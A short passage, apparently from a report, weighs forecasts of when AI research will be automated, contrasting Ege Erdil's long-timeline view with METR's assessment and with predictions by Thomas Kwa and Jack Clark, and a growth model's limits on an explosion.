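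Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that AI able to transform the economy was probably still decades away. Two studies he co-wrote give reasons to doubt a rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite one as finding diminishing returns in software, and the other as arguing that a shortage of good data could hold models back. If progress depends on data and experiments as much as on ideas, using many AI systems as researchers will not remove these limits.

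METR's assessment is the main evidence against such a long wait, because it found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled and that none of the expected limits was near. Someone who shares Erdil's view can answer that a single large boost to research would explain one year's speed-up, and that the material Anthropic removed includes the evidence on bottlenecks.

Other forecasts fall in between. METR lists a simple model by Thomas Kwa, published in February 2026, that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In the growth model, however, full automation would not necessarily lead to an explosion. Progress would still slow down if λ/β were below 1 or if experiments could not keep up.
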